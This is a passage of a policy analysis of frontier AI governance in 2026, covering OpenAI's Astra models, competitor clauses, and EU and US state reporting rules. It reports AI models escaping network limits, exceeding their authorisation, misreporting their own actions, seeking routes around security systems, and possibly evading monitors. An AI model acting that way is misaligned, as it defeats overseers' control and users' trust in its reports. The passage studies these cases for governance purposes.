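OpenAI has also specified who must stop a job when monitoring raises an alarm. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. The company expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

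The rule seems to have worked imperfectly in its first public test. On 20 September, a model in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours longer to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If this was an alert of the most serious kind, the teams took about five times as long as they should have. Control Room can now cut off a job within 35 seconds of a decision, so the main source of delay is now the time people take to decide.

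### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its rules for Critical models for the first time with GPT-6 Astra. The main dates are well documented because the company published three posts in less than four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity; pause internal work on it that did not meet stricter security controls | Internal tests from the previous few days and expert assessments |
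| 18 August | Disclose a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release; keep the largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face incident, Astra's abilities and the need for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour |
| 28 August | Restart the large run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Designate Astra as Critical; find its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests of its abilities, safeguards and behaviour |
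| 3 September | Begin the rollout, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted | Defenders should benefit while the risk of misuse stays low |

Two slowdowns overlapped. The two-week pause affected several models and followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. The restrictions of 7 August followed Astra's test results. Some of the restricted work was still on hold on 18 August because the teams had to move it to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because the release decision depended on it.

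OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of 6 August and published its warning the next day, before it had finished testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was the first to report the news. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

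The evidence that Astra was highly capable is strong. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control of it.

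Under OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can attack "many" hardened systems without human help. The published examples concern only a few, so OpenAI could have argued for the lower level. It chose the stricter reading, which counts in favour of its process.

The evidence for the safeguards is weaker. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The improvement is large, but an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not fully independent, and repeated ones should attract attention. The case for release therefore depends heavily on the filters and account monitoring behind the refusals. OpenAI described these in the announcement but gave no comparable success rate for them, leaving the details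 to the system card.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break rules without being told to. It gave the model very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting routes into the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried those routes in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. AISI's later tests suggested the opposite. OpenAI had promised on 7 August to involve government agencies and safety organisations, but the alignment results in its 1 September announcement came from OpenAI itself.

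The decision also covered who could use which functions, and under what safeguards. OpenAI first gave advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme named Daybreak Blue. The model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. If a monitor flags an action as possibly exceeding the model's authority, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the paid API stops.

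OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). If attackers get similar tools elsewhere, a hospital could become more exposed with every month its security team waits for access. Starting with a small group was still the better choice, because OpenAI can widen access later but cannot undo an attack.

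Two parts of the process look worse. OpenAI had expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient while the published version still had no Critical standard. OpenAI also did not name the person who made the decision or give SAG's recommendation in either the warning or the designation. Under the framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed.

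### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. OpenAI itself has published much less about this decision. In its November post, the company wrote that it was holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The details of the tests come from Jain's interview with the newspaper, which other outlets relayed.

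According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. In some tests it misreported its actions. Mint also reports that it sometimes continued with a project without asking for permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe.

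The model's greater persistence helps explain the problem. Earlier models sometimes gave up when a task became difficult, which OpenAI's staff call laziness. Training a model to persist makes it more useful, but a persistent model may also look for ways around restrictions that block it. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised action, and it decided that this version struck the wrong balance.

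Press reports disagree about how final the decision was. Mint's headline described a pause, while Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* called the release cancelled and reported that OpenAI would use the underlying model for further training towards later GPT-6 versions. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI has abandoned this version but not the line of models. OpenAI's phrase, "holding back", could mean either a pause or a cancellation. Mint also dates Astra's Critical designation to 3 September, two days after OpenAI's post, so OpenAI's documents are the more reliable source for dates.

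OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but withheld its successor, even though Astra had the more alarming capability finding. This is because a developer can limit a dangerous ability with filters and by choosing who gets access. It is much harder to guard against a model that misreports its own work, because users and monitors both rely partly on the model's reports. Vetting customers does not help when the model misreports its work to honest customers.

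The *Preparedness Framework* offers some formal basis for such a decision. It lists evidence that a model consistently follows its users' instructions among the arguments that the model will not cause harm by itself. But it does not specify how often a model may exceed its authority or misreport an action before OpenAI must withhold the model. The "bar" that Jain mentioned is therefore not public. When a later version passes, outsiders will not know whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered the bar. Publishing the tests and the pass mark would fix this, although OpenAI would need to keep some test cases secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

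### When competitors take fewer precautions

If a developer holds back a model, a rival may release a similar one with weaker safeguards. All three companies' policies have accounted for this possibility.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what has happened, find that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

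Under OpenAI's framework, SAG should also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. It could conclude that a safeguard matters less because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce any adjustment. The conditions in the competitor clause are only useful if SAG does not reach the same result through this ordinary assessment.

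The main argument for these clauses is about marginal risk, the extra harm that one more model causes. Suppose weaker filters on Heron-1 would let five criminal gangs a year use it for an attack. If four would otherwise have used a rival's model, Heron-1 adds one attack a year, and preventing it with strict filters would inconvenience thousands of honest users. But if only one would have, Heron-1 adds four. The developer cannot observe what the gangs would have done, and it has an incentive to assume that most had an alternative.

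If only careful developers pause, less careful ones may take the lead and gain customers, researchers and influence over the rules. A conditional promise to pause may also be more honest than an absolute one that a developer would abandon under pressure.

The clauses are harder to defend when several companies have them. Each company can cite another's release as a reason to relax its own safeguards, so the overall risk rises even though no single step looks large. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this but does not set a fixed minimum. OpenAI's filters could in theory drop to stopping 91% of attacks if the rival's stop 90%, or to 51% if the rival's stop only half. The requirement that overall risk not meaningfully increase should prevent the worst cases, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

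Marginal risk is also a poor argument for continuing to train a more capable model. A rival's existing model may reduce how much danger Heron-1 adds, but any added danger from the more capable Heron-2 would still be new.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. Its original 2023 policy implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety work could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the firm pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but any company has that freedom, so this does not replace the pledge.

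Anthropic added reporting and approval requirements. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company's Risk Reports cover overall risk, marginal risk and its reasons for continuing. Anthropic can therefore tell the public that the industry as a whole is creating an unacceptable risk, even while it decides to proceed. If a decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, both the board and the Trust must approve it.

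This is more candid than quietly lowering a threshold, but it means Anthropic might release a model on the same day that it publishes a report in which it describes the industry's risk as unacceptable. Such a report would help only if governments or other developers acted on it.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework similarly recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that DeepMind's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

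OpenAI's clause limits how far the company can relax its safeguards, while Anthropic's requires people outside management to agree. A better clause would do both and expire after a few months, so that a rival's temporary lapse did not justify a permanent change. In the EU, a competitor clause in a voluntary policy does not change a provider's legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes its compliance with the Code, contains no such clause and requires a written justification for every systemic risk the company accepts. OpenAI did not invoke its competitor clause in either of its announcements about Astra's capability level.

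### Reviewers under commercial pressure

Frontier developers have a lot to lose from delaying a release. According to DT Next's *High-wire act*, OpenAI was preparing in April 2026 for a possible stock market listing and cutting side projects to focus on products that make money, especially coding tools for businesses. Anthropic said that month that its annualised revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's was $24 billion.

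OpenAI had a lot to lose by withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and to Codex, its coding tool. The decision became public the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, on the same day that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. The company also accepted long interruptions to its research. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Glaese told reporters in August that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

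This is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes delay a launch for safety, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers could stop a launch the leaders wanted. There is no publicly known case of the chief executive disagreeing with a SAG recommendation against a release, so outsiders have not seen the most important part of the process tested.

The circumstances also made caution easier than usual. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Another embarrassing failure could have harmed OpenAI more than a delay would. A coding assistant that misreports what it has done is also a bad product, so the safety and sales teams had much the same reason to hold it back.

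A harder case would be a model that customers love but that puts other people at risk. GPT-6 Astra came closer to this, and it reached its first users 27 days after the public warning. OpenAI may well have done enough, but the reviewers had only those 27 days to assess new safeguards against an unprecedented level of cyber capability, and the company had already said it would eventually release the model.

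Pressure can also work slowly, by changing the rules that reviewers apply. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the first version of its policy and disclosed several shortcomings. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that rushing makes tests worse. That is plausible, but the review led to a looser deadline when more staff would also have solved the problem.

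Employees who disagree with a release need a way to say so. Anthropic and OpenAI both let staff report possible breaches of their safety policies. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help those who are unsure. At OpenAI, the disputed dismissal of three employees in October may discourage staff from using such channels.

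Outsiders may not hear about a disagreement either. Mowshowitz quotes the terms of Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, which bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that something is missing.

Internal reviewers will always depend on the company for their jobs, but OpenAI could easily make them harder to ignore. It could publish SAG's recommendation with each system card, since it already promises to give employees a summary. It could also have the Safety and Security Committee, rather than company leadership, appoint SAG's members. Before overruling SAG, the chief executive could be required to send written reasons to the committee, which has the power to reverse the decision. The chief executive could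 still release a model against SAG's advice.

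## Reports due when a model is released

A developer that releases a frontier model has to explain the decision in a confidential Model Report to the AI Office and in the public transparency reports that California and New York require. Developers usually publish a system card as well.

| | Model Report | California transparency report | New York transparency report | Voluntary system card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
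| Author | Signatory of the Code with a systemic-risk model | Any frontier developer | Same | Any developer |
| Reader | AI Office | Public | Public | Public |
| Deadline | When the model goes on the EU market; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Before or at deployment | Same, from 1 January 2027 | None |
| Required contents | Description of the model, test results, safeguards, outside findings and the case for release | Seven basic facts; large developers add four risk summaries | Same | None |
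| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, compliance with other laws | Same | No limit |
| Duty to update | When something materially undermines the case for release; at least every six months for the most capable models | New report for a "substantially modified" version | Same | None |

The Model Report column follows the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter. The state columns follow the statutes reproduced by Public.Law and the New York State Senate.

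Both states accept a system card that contains the required information, so one public document can satisfy both. A developer that uses its card this way breaks the law if the card omits a required item or contains a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The EU and state reports draw on much of the same work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53, includes procedures for writing and updating Model Reports.

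### What smaller and large developers owe

In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish its website address and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This information could fit on one page and does not have to mention any dangers.

A large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework for that model. A developer below the revenue threshold does not have to provide these summaries. It must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but it can comply by making no statements about it. New York's fines for a missing report also apply only to large developers.

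A large developer has to summarise only the risk assessments it made under its framework, so the quality of the summaries depends on that framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and did not do so. If the complaint is right, OpenAI is in trouble for breaking a commitment that a more cautious company would not have made.

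In the EU, every signatory to the Code with a systemic-risk model must submit a Model Report, whatever its revenue, although smaller companies may give less detail if they lack the capacity. A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to submit a Model Report, but must show compliance in another way.

### What a Model Report has to argue

In a Model Report, the signatory has to justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable, and explain the safety margin it used.

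Suppose the developer of Heron-1 is about to release a successor, Heron-2, with the stricter filters from the earlier hospital scenario. Those filters let through 1% of the 200 criminal gangs, which brings the estimate to 0.1 attacks a year. If the developer is willing to accept one attack a year, it has a tenfold margin and must explain why that is enough.

The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the model's full abilities. Without filters, none of the 200 gangs would be blocked, and the estimate would be 10 attacks a year, a hundred times higher than with them. The AI Office would see from this comparison that the case for Heron-2 depends on its filters and could focus its questions on them.

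The report must then list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For Heron-2, one condition would be evidence that more than 10% of gangs could get past the filters, since the estimate would then exceed one attack a year. Listing these conditions before launch makes it harder for the developer to decide later that an awkward finding doesn't matter. If one of them occurs, the developer has to update the report.

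The signatory must include or link to any available reports from the external evaluators who tested the model and from independent reviewers of its security, as far as confidentiality allows. It does not have to endorse the reports. It must say why it chose those evaluators and whether their findings influenced the decision. If no external evaluator tested the model, the signatory must show that one of the Code's exceptions applied.

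The word "available" leaves out results published only after launch, such as AISI's on GPT-6 Astra. A signatory might still have to update its report after a late result, but only if that result materially undermined the case for release.

The AI Office also receives evidence that lets it check the developer's interpretation. The signatory must provide all test results relevant to systemic risk, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Random selection prevents the developer from picking flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If a model misbehaved in 5% of runs, there would be a 77% chance (0.95^5) that none of the five showed it. The Office can ask for more samples, and should for any test that decided the outcome.

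Some of the required information is commercially very sensitive. The signatory must describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months. It must also report discoveries that materially change the wider risk, such as a much more efficient architecture or a new way to improve models by adding computing power.

### Late and interim reports

A developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The Office does not approve the release, and the Code sets no waiting period, so the developer could submit the report at the same time as it releases the model.

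A signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but the signatory must provide an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for accepting the risk, the conditions that would undermine that justification, how the company decided, and any changes to the wider risk. It can omit the test results, the samples and the outside evaluators' reports. The Office could therefore have the developer's argument for about three weeks before it receives most of the evidence.

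The signatory can deliver the report late, but must still complete the full risk assessment before release. A short delay matters most when the developer publishes the weights, because thousands of people could have copied them by the fifteenth day. The Office would be right to grant extensions more sparingly for open-weight models, and to question the good faith of a company that needs one for every launch.

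Neither state law has an equivalent extension, so a large developer cannot lawfully deploy a model before finishing its risk summaries.

### A timetable for one release

Heron-2's developer has signed the Code and counts as a large frontier developer. It trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it through a paid interface in the EU, California and New York on Wednesday 24 February 2027. On Monday 24 May, it releases a version that is much better at finding software flaws after further reinforcement learning. The responsible executives approved the updated Model Report on Thursday 20 May.

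| Date in 2027 | What is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| By 1 January | Disclosure statement about the company | New York's DIGIT office |
| 24 February | Model Report, or an interim report | AI Office |
| 24 February | Transparency report with risk summaries | Public, for California and New York |
| 24 February | Training-data summary | Public, for the EU |
| 17 March | Full Model Report, if the February one was interim | AI Office |
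| Before 24 May | New full risk assessment and updated Model Report completed | Kept by the developer until delivery |
| 24 May | New transparency report, if the version is "substantially modified" | Public, for California and New York |
| 27 May | Updated Model Report with a changelog | AI Office |
| Late November | Next regular update, unless an exception applies | AI Office |

The developer does not need a new disclosure statement in New York for either version of Heron-2. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, main owners and contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, when those details change materially, or when ownership of the model changes hands. Summaries of the risks from internal use follow a separate quarterly schedule. The National Law Review advises developers to keep one inventory of their publications, update dates and redaction decisions.

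The Code requires the developer to finish updating the Model Report before releasing the new version, but gives it five business days from approval to send the update to the AI Office. In May, the AI Office could therefore receive the updated report three days after customers receive the new version. With the full 15-day extension, the deadline would be 17 June.

The November update is due if Heron-2 is still among the developer's most capable models on the market. The developer can skip the update if Heron-2 has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will take its place in that group within a month, or if Heron-2 qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every identified risk.

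In the EU, new evidence can also require an updated report when the model has not changed. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. If new incidents materially undermined the case for a model already on sale, a signatory would have to revise that model's report. The states require a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, so those reports can become outdated while the model stays the same.

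### What counts as "substantially modified"

Neither state defines a "substantially modified" model. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report. A smaller frontier developer must also issue a new report after such a change, but it does not have to publish a framework, so it may have no stated criterion.

Heron-2's May version is an easy case because the developer has retrained the model and greatly increased a dangerous ability. Other changes are harder:

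| Change after launch | EU Model Report | State transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| New tool for running code, with the same weights | Update if abilities or risks change materially | Unclear, since the model is the same but can do more |
| More computing for each answer | Update if abilities or risks change materially | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Looser biology filters | Update if this materially undermines the case for release | Unclear, since the filters belong to the service |
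| Small training updates every month | Update when the combined change is material | Depends on which earlier version the developer uses for comparison |

The Code is clearer because it lists additional tools, further training and more computing power when the model runs as possible reasons for an update. It also treats a model with different safeguards as a different version of the same model. Developers still have to judge which changes are material, but they cannot dismiss a change just because the weights are the same.

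On a narrow reading of the state laws, only further training modifies a model. This fits how the laws count computing power, since they add a change to the total only if it uses more computing power. On a broader reading, any change counts if it substantially affects what users can do with the model. The broader reading better serves the report's purpose. When Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters in August 2026, it may have changed the practical risk more than a month of extra training would have. But if every filter adjustment required a new report, developers might put off fixing filters that block harmless requests.

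A developer could settle most cases by setting a numerical trigger in its framework, such as a fixed increase in a dangerous-capability score or in the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. It should compare each version with the last one that received a full report, so that small changes cannot accumulate unnoticed. New York's office could use its power to make rules under the act to require this.

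### Late and missing cards

In 2025, developers could publish a model or system card late, or not at all, without breaking any of these rules. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an "experimental" model and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. New York's legislature later called for mandatory, standardised disclosures.

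Neither company could defend its approach as easily now. California's law, in force since January 2026, has no exemption for experimental models, and it defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, regardless of what the developer thinks of its abilities. Publishing the report three weeks after deploying a model that exceeds the computing threshold breaches the law.

Chinese developers still rarely publish safety results. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results available by launch. According to the firm, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and do not require developers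 to publish risk assessments based on a model's capabilities.

The Chinese figures do not prove that American law has made the difference. Most of the period came before SB 53, many of the 857 models sampled must have been far from the frontier, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Companies may also have run tests they did not publish.

### Two recent system cards

Anthropic published a single system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Google published a short model card and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The table compares these documents with the items on California's list that are most informative about risk and access.

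| Required item | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Coding, computer use, science and long professional tasks | Almost any task that benefits from a more capable model |
| Restrictions | Usage Policy; biological and cyber safeguards | Google's safety policies; a trusted-access programme |
| Risk assessments | Chemical and biological weapons, AI research, misalignment, cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks |
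| Results | CB-1 but not CB-2; low risk from misalignment | Google could not rule out several of its thresholds |
| Outside evaluators | External testing of its abilities in AI research | Independent testing, including for weapons risks |
| Other steps | Expanded biological safeguards; a wider margin against jailbreaks | Safeguards during use; monitoring and account enforcement after launch |

Both companies address all four subjects that California requires large developers to summarise. Anthropic also published unflattering results outside those four subjects. When tested as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

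The timing of Google's report is harder to assess. Google began giving trusted cyber defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model*. Google's safety report is dated October 2026, and Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October.

If the September access counted as deployment, California required the risk summaries by 30 September. Google may have met that deadline with another document, such as the model card. It could also argue that the early access was mainly for evaluation, since the company was collecting feedback and adjusting the safeguards.

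A long report can cover everything on the list and still be hard to use. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi says the model card is 14 pages long and the safety report 217, and he welcomes that division. But he finds many of the scores impossible to interpret. He also accuses Google of comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. California's ban on misleading statements would probably not cover such comparisons, because it concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

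### Publication and confidentiality

Publishing a report lets outsiders challenge the company's conclusions. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, which depends partly on whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputed this judgment because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times.

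METR's estimate of 1.9 is so close to the threshold of two, with a range that extends well past it, that it gives good reason to doubt a confident finding that the model falls short. It does not settle the matter, because it is still slightly below two and concerned a newer internal model. If Anthropic and METR had reported only to a regulator, nobody else could have noticed the tension between their reports.

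Publication should also make models easier to compare, but so far it has done this badly. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) explains that developers often test different things. Even when two companies report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. These differences weaken one of the main reasons for SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a way to generate evidence for future policy. New York's act does not prescribe any tests, but the state's new office can add publication requirements and could start by asking for a few common tests with fixed settings.

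Developers have good reasons to keep some of the evidence secret. A precise account of the errors in a model's instructions for making a virus could help an attacker correct them, and a description of a successful jailbreak could help people repeat it. Details of a new architecture would mostly benefit competitors.

Fear of lawsuits may also lead developers to write less in public about the dangers they know of. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and accused it of testing models "it knew to be dangerous", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Confidential reporting reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the AI Office can fine the companies whose reports it reads.

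When a developer redacts a document that state law requires, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted text for five years, but neither state requires it to send that text to anyone. These rules have limited effect on the risk section of a transparency report because the law requires only summaries there, and a developer can leave an embarrassing detail out of a summary without marking a redaction, provided the summary is not misleading.

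The Code also commits signatories to publishing a summary of the Model Report, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't need to publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

Developers could avoid much of this conflict by publishing their conclusions and giving the sensitive methods only to regulators. The public could then learn which thresholds a model came close to, how wide the safety margin was and what evidence would reopen the decision, while attackers and competitors would gain little. California does not require developers to publish what evidence would reopen the decision, although every signatory that submits a Model Report must already describe it to the AI Office.

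## Internal use and incident reporting

A developer has to publish or submit its release reports when it launches a model. By then, its staff may have used the model for months, often with fewer safeguards than customers will get.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why the same model can be riskier inside the company than outside it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions that don't refuse requests. They may also let the model read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Even if the developer says nothing, a regulator may learn of a problem with a public product through complaints, outside research or press coverage, but internal use produces few such signals.

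Developers now rely heavily on these internal models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most testing before a release. The comparison is imperfect because the 24 hours covered only one kind of test, but it suggests that testing standards can be much lower for internal use than for release.

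There are good reasons to treat internal use somewhat differently from public release. A developer knows who its employees are, controls the computers they use and can switch a model off quickly. Researchers also need unrestricted models to study dangerous behaviour. But a model that helps build its successor could insert a flaw into the code or corrupt the training data, and the harm might appear only in a later model that passes its own release tests.

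### What the laws require

California's and New York's laws cover internal use explicitly. The EU's rules cover it less directly, mainly through the Code's commitment to manage risk throughout a model's life.

| | EU, for signatories of the Code | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Covers the model's whole life, including development | Covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model evading oversight | Same |
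| Review of risks | At points the developer fixes in advance | Before the developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company | Same |
| Regular report on internal use | None | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule communicated in writing | Same kind of summary, within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter or on another agreed written schedule |
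| Recipient | – | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT |

The state duties in this table apply only to large frontier developers. The summaries are confidential. New York's 30-day deadline comes from current Department of Financial Services guidance, according to the National Law Review. Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers' frameworks to cover internal use.

Neither California nor New York defines "extensively". A hundred engineers using a model to tidy up code might count as extensive use, and so might two engineers letting it manage an entire training run. A definition based only on the number of users would miss the second case, which is probably more dangerous. Until a regulator or court defines the term, each developer has to choose its own definition.

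The quarterly schedule can also mean that the state receives a summary months after staff start using a model. Suppose staff start using Heron-2, the example model from the previous section, on 4 January 2027, about seven weeks before its release on 24 February. New York's summary for that quarter is due on 30 April, nine weeks after the release. If staff start using a model on the first day of a quarter, the summary could arrive four months later.

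Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. Each change may look too small to report, but by March the system is much more capable. The Code's trigger, a material change, suits this case better than a fixed date, although the signatory decides what is material.

The content of the summaries is a bigger weakness than their timing. California and New York do not require a developer to attach its test results or logs, and neither law provides a way to check a summary against what happens inside the company. A developer that had not looked hard enough for risks could honestly report a low risk, and the state would have little basis for disagreeing.

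In the EU, a Model Report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or test other models. But the AI Office receives the report only when the model goes on the market. Before then, the office mainly sees the developer's framework, which describes general procedures. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot ask detailed questions about a system if they don't know it exists. This problem is less serious in the EU than they suggest, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The AI Office can therefore know about a large model early, even without knowing how staff are using it. New York's register, by contrast, identifies developers but not their internal models.

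### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose questions for developers to answer about the models they use internally. The questions also cover models available to customers if staff give those models "privileged tasks" such as AI research, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core systems. This is sensible because a model with access to a training run can do damage that it cannot do as a public product.

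The questions fall under four headings:

| Subject | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models are ahead of public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of computing used to run them |
| Use | Types of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; tests for misalignment |
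| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

If a developer will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with the behaviours it monitors and its planned responses, the gap between its internal and public models, its safeguards, and human review of changes to the training process. They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

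The question about human review is especially useful because it is hard to answer vaguely. But a percentage alone could be misleading. If experts review 90% of 1,000 changes a month, 100 go unreviewed. If AI then helps the company make 4,000 changes a month and the percentage stays the same, 400 go unreviewed. Developers should therefore report the number of unreviewed changes as well as the percentage reviewed.

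Developers have reasonable objections to this much disclosure. Competitors could infer from a sudden increase in the computing used by internal models that a new model is coming, and might speed up their own work in response. A detailed account of the monitoring could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, get around it. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reports would solve most of these problems.

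A longer report would not solve the verification problem. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to confirm a developer's answers without access to its systems. They point to a 2026 assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Repeating such assessments regularly would make the state summaries much more credible.

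### The incidents of July 2026

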